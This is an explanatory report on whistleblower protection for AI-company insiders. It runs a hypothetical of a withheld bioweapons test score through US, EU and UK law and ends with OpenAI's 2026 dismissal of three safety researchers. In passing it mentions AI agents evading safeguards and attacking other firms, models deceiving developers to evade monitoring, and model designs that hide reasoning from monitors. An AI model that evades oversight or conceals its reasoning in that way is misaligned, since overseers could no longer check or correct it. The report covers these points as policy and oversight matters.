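Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason not to publish it, since someone considering a job at xAI might want to know how it treats complaints.

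| Company | Full policy published by January 2026 | Who can report | Anonymity, recipient and retaliation | Is a misleading system card reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Staff and others working for it; former staff where EU law requires | Anonymous line run by Compliance; retaliation banned | Not named, but could fit as misconduct or a safety concern |
| Anthropic | In part | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Anonymous tool; Responsible Scaling Officer or president; retaliation banned | If it breaks the Responsible Scaling Policy |
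| Google DeepMind | No | Broad coverage, on the evidence of its rating | No full text to check | No full text to check |
| Meta | No | Narrow coverage, on the evidence of its rating | No full text to check | No full text to check |
| xAI | No | Employees only | No full text to check | No full text to check |

The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted employees to be able to send complaints to an independent expert organisation, but none of the published procedures provides for this. OpenAI and Anthropic employees can go to a regulator, but a regulator may lack the expertise or the legal power to judge an evaluation that broke no law.

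### How outsiders rate the policies

In its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the Future of Life Institute also scored the policies out of 10, including some that companies described only in survey answers. The table gives selected scores.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people protected | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| How easily those people can find the policy | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
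| Information on reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall average | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Google had the highest average, although outsiders could not read its full policy. Its 0.1 lead over OpenAI means little, especially since the scores are from November 2025, before OpenAI rewrote its policy and Anthropic published part of its own. The gap between these three companies and the other two is more meaningful. But all three scored 7 or 8 for reporting channels, access and coverage and less than 5 overall, so they did much worse on other parts of the assessment.

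Meta improved in the institute's July 2026 index, which called the quality scores of Meta's policy reasonable. But the index said that Meta undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta employees therefore have to consider both the policy and what the company did to someone who spoke.

A safety framework can also encourage staff to raise concerns, which risk managers call a "speak-up culture". Stelling and colleagues rate this as part of risk governance, which covers who makes and checks decisions about risk. Their percentage scores reflect whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is, so a company could score badly if its whistleblowing rules are in a separate document.

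The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is easier to improve than areas such as risk analysis because other industries already offer examples to follow. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other industries can check decisions without answering to the managers who made them.

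### Whether staff trust the channels

In July 2025 AIWI began the "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which more than 35 academics, former AI employees and organisations supported. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes between disclosing that a policy exists, publishing its text, and publishing evidence of how well it works, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and people who left after reporting. None of the six AI companies AIWI assessed had published such evidence. By comparison, 54% of some 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

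The trade-secret objection is weak here, because a complaints procedure contains no model designs or training methods. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, nevertheless responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI.

AIWI interviewed and surveyed current and former insiders at leading AI companies, and says a large share did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or might be a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone planning an anonymous complaint.

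AIWI does not say how many people took part or how it chose them, and insiders who distrust their employers may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The answers show that such fears exist at these companies, but not how common they are.

Employees have some reason to fear retaliation for reporting internally. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their organisations. Part of the explanation is that most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75% of those who received SEC awards in 2021. The two figures describe different groups, so the difference between them is only a rough sign of extra danger. But an employer can retaliate only if it knows or suspects who complained, and a signed internal report identifies that person. AIWI therefore advises insiders with a serious concern to consult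 an independent lawyer before using a company channel.

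## Does the law protect an employee who reports a withheld result?

Under most whistleblower laws, whether an insider at an AI company is protected depends on who they are, what they report and to whom. The company might retaliate, for example by dismissing them, or it might sue them for breaking an NDA or revealing a trade secret. Some laws protect only against retaliation or only against such lawsuits.

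Suppose Norvane, the invented developer, is about to release a new model. Under the company's published safety policy, a model counts as dangerous if it correctly answers more than 50 of 100 expert-level questions about making biological weapons. An early version answered 38 correctly, but the version Norvane will release answered 64. In the system card, Norvane reports only the 38 and claims that the model is below its threshold. Ravi, an engineer in San Francisco who maintains the testing software, finds both scores in the logs. He could tell his manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist.

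### California's general rule

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects almost all public and private employees in the state. Work Lawyers, an employment-law guide, calls it unusually broad because it covers reports of violations of almost any law, while many federal statutes cover only particular industries or kinds of misconduct.

Ravi would need reasonable cause to believe that his information shows a breach of a state or federal statute or a local, state or federal regulation, but he doesn't have to be right. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, he can tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over him, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. He can also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The list does not include private evaluators or journalists.

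It would not matter if his manager already knew about the 64. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that section 1102.5 protects a report even when the recipient already knows about the violation. The case involved a bartender who had complained to her boss about unpaid wages.

An employer that retaliates can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act, according to Shouse Law Group, and may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* adds that firing someone for such a report would probably be wrongful even without this law, because it would violate public policy.

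The rule's main weakness is that Ravi has to connect the omission to a law. Before 2026 he would have struggled, because California had no statute specifically requiring an accurate account of a model's catastrophic risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the same problem led to the "Right to Warn" letter. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help its signatories, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

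### Who gets the extra protection in SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It made certain misleading statements about AI risk illegal, which gave every employee in California something new to report under section 1102.5. It also gave additional rights to a smaller group, defined as "covered employees".

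These rights apply only at a frontier developer, a company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's copy of the law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

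Ines, who designs safety tests and interprets the results, would probably qualify. Ravi keeps the tests running but does not assess anything, so Norvane could argue that he does not qualify. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

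SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of it under section 1102.5, so "illusion" is too strong for Ravi's case. He can report an illegal system card even if he is not a covered employee. But neither law would protect him for reporting a danger that broke no rule, whereas Ines would be protected if the danger were catastrophic. An economist or a lawyer who learned of such a danger from a colleague would be in Ravi's position.

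### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Ines could report that Norvane's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must materially contribute to an incident on the scale that SB 53 requires (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

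- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

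The score of 64 belongs to the first category, but Norvane could argue that the questions test knowledge anyone can find in a textbook, and that answering them is very different from helping someone build a weapon. Ines would need reasonable cause to believe otherwise. Norvane's own threshold would help her, because the company had decided in advance that a score above 50 was dangerous.

### When a system card breaks the law

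Ines and Ravi have an easier argument if they report that the system card is misleading than if they report the danger itself. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its most powerful models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They can use the system card to publish the risk summaries that SB 53 requires at release.

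Assume that Norvane is large enough for all these duties. The table applies them to several things it might publish or withhold.

| What Norvane does | Probable position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Reports the 38, omits the 64 and claims to be below its threshold | A misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| Reports the 64 but falsely claims to have followed its safety policy | A false statement about compliance |
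| Publishes a card with nothing about biological risk | No false statement, but a missing summary if the test was part of its safety framework |
| Reports the 64, removes the test questions and explains why | Lawful if the removal was necessary for public safety |
| Refuses to publish an economist's paper on job losses | Outside the law |

SB 53 does not cover the economics paper because job losses are not deaths, injuries or property damage, and the law does not require a company to publish its economic research. It would therefore not protect an OpenAI economist who reported a blocked paper to the state, however important the finding. The economist could use section 1102.5 only by connecting the decision to block the paper with another law, such as one against misleading investors.

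A large developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its published framework. In the example of the card with no biological results, Norvane might not have to mention the 64 if a researcher had obtained it in an informal experiment, but the company still could not claim that all its tests had gone well.

Norvane also has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The person who wrote the system card may have seen only a manager's summary with the 38 in it, while the manager who left out the 64 may have known what it meant. SB 53 does not specify whose state of mind counts in that case, and a court may have to decide.

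Ravi's protection doesn't depend on that defence, which concerns Norvane's liability. He needs only reasonable cause to believe that the card broke the law, and two scores on opposite sides of a published threshold would be good evidence.

### Whom a covered employee can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. It also lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. A developer may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures, so Norvane could not use Ines's NDA to stop her from sending the score to the attorney general.

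SB 53 does not name California's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient of employees' protected disclosures, even though developers report serious incidents to that office. Ines could still report a violation to it under section 1102.5, which covers any government agency. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists private evaluators such as METR as recipients. The US government's own model testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, probably count as a federal authority, so whether a conversation with an evaluator is protected could depend on who employs the evaluator.

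Neither California law would protect Ines if she went to a journalist. A report to the attorney general may not reach the public either, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports, in aggregate and without names.

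Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and the company must give monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This requirement partly fills a gap that AIWI found in OpenAI's policy, which gave employees no direct route to the board committee. However, the company still runs the channel and investigates itself.

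Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. Greenberg Traurig (2025), in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, says the reminders go to all employees, but the statute requires them only for covered employees, so Ravi might never receive one.

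### What Ines could win

If Norvane dismissed Ines, she would first have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. Norvane would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she won, a court could order Norvane to pay her legal fees.

She could also ask for an injunction before trial, for example to stop the dismissal. The judge would have to consider whether the company's conduct might frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal by Norvane would not by itself suspend the order. This helps an employee who cannot live without a salary for the years a lawsuit may take. California offers a similar burden of proof and similar injunctions under section 1102.5, so Ravi would lose little here by not being a covered employee.

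Neither of them could sue Norvane over the misleading card itself, because only the attorney general can do that. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns more than $500 million. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the fine.

### Federal law when investors have been misled

No general US statute protects every private employee who reports a danger from AI. But securities law could apply if withholding a result made a statement to investors misleading. Suppose Norvane, an AI lab, told investors that its new model had passed all its safety tests and would go on sale in March. A withheld result showing otherwise could matter to them because it might delay the launch or expose the company to lawsuits.

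Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe how the US Department of Labor once read this protection narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court confirmed that it covers employees of a public company's contractors.

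If Norvane is privately owned, Ravi would look to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids employers, including privately owned ones, to retaliate against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection applies only to someone who has reported to the SEC. If Ravi told his manager on Monday and Norvane fired him for it on Tuesday, writing to the SEC on Wednesday would not bring that dismissal under Dodd-Frank. An employee who followed a company's advice to raise concerns internally first could lose this protection without knowing it.

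Going to a journalist is risky under federal securities law too. Boeing fired two auditors for giving information to a newspaper, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect leaks to the press.

The SEC's existing AI cases are about exaggerated claims. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions two investment advisers that settled SEC charges over their claims to use AI. Those cases show that a false statement about AI can break securities law. An omitted safety score is a harder case because the SEC would have to show that the omission mattered to investors.

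The federal False Claims Act could also apply if Norvane sold the model to the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of any money recovered, and it protects employees who do so from retaliation. Ravi would need evidence that Norvane had obtained government money by deception, for instance by certifying in a contract that the model met its biological-risk threshold.

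Under Sarbanes-Oxley, it is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues note that this provision would not cover most whistleblowing, including reports to Congress.

### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

A company that cannot lawfully dismiss an employee might still threaten to sue over the documents. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes part of that threat. Under the Act, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal.

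Ravi would therefore have immunity if he sent the logs confidentially to the attorney general, directly or through his own lawyer, but not if he sent them to METR or a newspaper. An employee with the unpublished economics paper may still have no suspected violation to report.

The immunity from trade-secret claims doesn't forbid dismissal, so someone who wants to disclose a confidential AI result often needs a second law to protect their job. The immunity also doesn't excuse other illegal acts, such as breaking into a colleague's account to get the logs. Separately, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC.

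Katyal's article describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking an NDA. Wylie told journalists about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested tens of millions of Facebook profiles for political advertising, and his disclosures set off several federal inquiries.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create the first federal protection written for people who work at AI companies. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill.

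The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so Ravi would qualify. According to Legal 500, it would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Gitau and colleagues write that it would also protect reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not require that the danger be one that might kill 50 people. An employee could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress.

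An employee who won would be entitled to reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The company could not use a contract to waive these rights, or an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to keep the case out of court. The employee would normally have six years to bring a claim.

But Ravi might still have trouble, because SB 53 is a state law and breaking it would not violate federal law. He could argue that the system card was also a deceptive business practice under federal law. Otherwise he would have to show both that the 64 was evidence of a substantial and specific danger and that Norvane had failed to respond appropriately. Norvane could point to almost any response, such as a filter it had added the previous week. Gitau and colleagues think this would give employers a built-in defence, and recommend protecting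 reports of the danger regardless of how the company responded.

They also want the bill to cover staff of outside evaluators, who may discover that a lab reported its results selectively but are not the lab's employees or contractors. The proposed definition would include anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called for legal "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators alongside whistleblower protections, but SB 53 includes no such safe harbor.

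The bill does not protect an employee who goes public, even after the authorities have ignored a warning. It doesn't mention shares or visas either. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee has not yet earned. They also want it to forbid retaliation through a person's immigration status, since an engineer who needs an employer's sponsorship may lose the right to stay in the country as well as a salary.

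The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so if this one does not pass by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

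### Could Congress cancel the state protections?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Congress is considering a bill that might do so. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to outside review. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One section would stop states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

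Trahan has since reworked the bill so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them.

Even the earlier version might leave Ravi some protection. If Congress replaced California's publishing duties with federal ones, a misleading report from Norvane could break federal law. Section 1102.5 protects employees' reports about federal statutes as well as state ones, so Ravi could still rely on it. He would be worse off if Congress removed the state duties without creating an equivalent duty that he could accuse Norvane of breaking.

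### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section like California's. Employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects current and former employees and many individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer has broken the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

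If Ravi worked in Norvane's New York office, he could report the 64 as a danger without proving that the card was illegal or that more than 50 people might die. He could tell a supervisor or a public body, but he would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell Norvane before going to the public body, with exceptions such as when he reasonably expects someone to destroy the evidence.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would similarly help an employee who reports a withheld result, whether or not he could also use SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. Since January 2025, the general act has protected employees who tell a supervisor or a government agency about what they believe in good faith to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither this act nor New York's section 740 generally covers a leak to a newspaper.

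A proposal in Utah would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called the whole bill "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reported.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than SB 53. It applies to anyone who learns of a breach through work, including current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff. It also protects colleagues who help them. If Norvane had hired an evaluation company to test its model, that company's employees could qualify for protection.

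The directive covers only breaches of EU law in particular fields. Breaches of the AI Act have been covered since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of that act, so people who report one no longer need to rely on another field, such as product safety or consumer protection. The directive takes effect through national laws, so an engineer in Norvane's Dublin office would bring a claim under Irish law.

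The AI Act does not require developers to publish a system card, so a doctored one is not necessarily a breach. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and keep technical documents for their supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. If Norvane left the 64 out of those documents, or gave the office misleading information when it asked, an employee would have a strong case for reporting a breach. If the office had the score and only the public card omitted it, the case would be weaker. The AI Act focuses more than California's law on what a company tells the regulator, and less on what it tells the public.

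The omission could still break EU consumer law if it misled people who bought the model. But the directive would generally not cover a decision to withhold an economics paper, and neither does SB 53.

An employee can report through the company's own channel or go straight to a public authority. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the sender answer follow-up questions. Until August 2026, people who used the tool did not have the specific protection of Article 87. Since then, a report to the office about a breach of the AI Act has qualified for the same protection as a report to a national authority.

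The directive protects disclosure to the public, including through a journalist, in limited circumstances. One is when the person first reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. A national authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If an employee in Dublin reported the 64 in January and the authority had done nothing by the end of April, the law would usually protect them if they went to a newspaper.

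Someone can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. A model that could help make a biological weapon and is due to go on sale next week might meet the first condition, though Norvane would reply that a test score is not an emergency.

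An employee who told METR about the result in private would probably be unprotected under this scheme, unless Norvane had appointed the evaluator to receive internal reports. METR is not a public authority, and telling one evaluator in confidence does not make the information public.

Under the directive, a person whose report meets the conditions is also not liable for breaking an NDA or revealing trade secrets, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Employees cannot sign these rights away. If an employee suffers harm at work after reporting, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for another reason.

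### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of SB 53, but its general whistleblowing law covers dangers as well as illegal acts. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects employees, agency staff and many contractors if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of either.

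An engineer in London could therefore argue that the missing 64 concealed a danger, even if no British law required Norvane to publish a system card. The hardest part would be showing that the danger was probable enough. The act covers a danger that exists or is "likely" to arise, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A biological attack aided by the model might be catastrophic but still very improbable. The engineer could answer that selling the model already endangers people by increasing the risk of an attack.

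The act sets stricter conditions for disclosures outside the company. A report to the employer needs only the reasonable belief described above. The government keeps a list of regulators and other bodies that can receive reports in their own fields, and an employee who goes to one of them must reasonably believe the information is substantially true. The list is organised around existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, but Britain has no general AI regulator. A report to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, would qualify on these terms only if the institute were on the list.

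An engineer who went to a journalist or a private evaluator would have to meet further conditions. The disclosure must not be for personal gain, and it must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Usually the engineer must also have raised the matter with the employer or a listed body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or that evidence would be concealed. An "exceptionally serious" failure can excuse someone from going to the employer first, and the engineer could argue that hiding a biological-weapons result was that serious.

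The law treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the employee followed a procedure that the employer had authorised. Talking to an evaluator could therefore be safe if the company's complaints procedure named the evaluator, and risky otherwise. An NDA could not change this, because any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure has no effect.

### How the same disclosure fares in different places

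The table assumes that the employee honestly and reasonably believes the system card is misleading. "Yes" means that the law would probably protect the employee from retaliation for the disclosure. As far as is known, no court had decided the points in the last column by the end of November 2026.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Private evaluator | Journalist | Not yet decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
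| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Whether omitting a bad score makes a card misleading under SB 53 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for a covered employee | Yes, if the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No | Whether an engineer who only maintains the tests is a covered employee |
| US securities law | Yes at a public company; generally no at a private one | Yes, if investors were misled and the report goes to the SEC | No | No | Whether an omitted safety score matters enough to investors |
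| Proposed federal AI act | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Not in force |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No | Whether a high test score shows a substantial and specific danger |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | The same point as in New York |
| European Union | Yes, if it concerns a breach of EU law | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not | Only in the circumstances described above | Whether omitting a score from a public card can breach the AI Act |
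| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, if on the government's list for that subject | Under strict conditions | Under strict conditions | Whether a small chance of a catastrophe makes danger "likely" |

For an engineer in San Francisco, reporting to a government agency is usually safest. Telling an evaluator is as legally risky as telling a journalist, which may surprise employees who regard evaluators as colleagues with the same aims. OpenAI accused three researchers it dismissed in 2026 of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

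An employee who is dismissed after making a protected disclosure may struggle to prove why. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and warning about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which account is true.

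SB 53's protection for reporting a danger would probably not have covered her concerns about child safety, because they did not involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Section 1102.5 could have applied if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law. She would then have needed to show only that her objections contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In Britain, an employee claiming unfair dismissal has to persuade a tribunal that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder when the company had several complaints about the employee.

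Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as a disciplinary complaint that predates the report. The rule would help most when an employee has a dated report and a dismissal letter but no access to the managers' messages. It would help less if the company waited more than 90 days to punish the employee.

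## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything and believe the company punished them for pressing it on safety. Neither side has published the records that could settle the dispute, and nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed them over a suppressed evaluation result. The dismissals gave practical importance to a distinction in California law, which treats telling a government agency very differently from telling an outside evaluator.

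### Their work on monitorability

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called a chain of thought, made the models better at maths and coding, and also let people see how a model had arrived at an action. Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal article that gives the fullest account of the case.

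A developer could lose this advantage by building a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", and writes down fewer of its steps. Such a model may be more capable, so a company that avoids the design on its own could fall behind. Opponents of the design have therefore sought an agreement among companies. But researchers at competing labs can't negotiate one without discussing designs that their employers want to keep secret.

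In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor chains of thought. Wang co-authored it, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI therefore already knew what Balesni and Korbak would argue for when it hired them.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

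A document can hint at confidential work even after its author has removed the explicit secrets. If a researcher asks rival labs to renounce a particular design, they may guess that his employer is trying it. A careful employee and a nervous company could disagree in good faith about whether such a proposal was safe to share.

Korbak's outside contacts began with the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI made him the main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. He said he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had given Greenblatt access for the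 investigation, but he was also campaigning on the subject that the company most wanted to keep from outsiders.

Wang was better known for her work on slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. She and her colleagues said in their later letter to OpenAI that she had coined the term "pacing" for such a slowdown, according to KJZZ. She was one of the 1,386 employees who signed the July open letter on pacing.

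### From a news story to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI then launched Astra and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had deployed Astra only weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and attacked other firms. By then the public knew that Astra was harder to monitor, but the details of its design were still valuable to a competitor.

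Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company, though it gives no date.

Later in September, OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, a request employees can hardly feel free to refuse when it comes from people investigating them. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators examined the phones and saw that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

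A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, but they may have happened slightly earlier, because The Wall Street Journal, which first reported them that day, wrote that OpenAI had told employees "recently".

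OpenAI gave its first public explanation that day. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Common Dreams reported. The company did not identify the researchers, the outside organisation or the information.

On 8 October the three published a letter, which Financial Express says was addressed to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

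In the letter, they denied being the source for The Information's article. They wrote that they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied on X the next morning, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a note, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry. On 7 October, an unnamed research leader had told staff that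 OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### A different reason for each researcher

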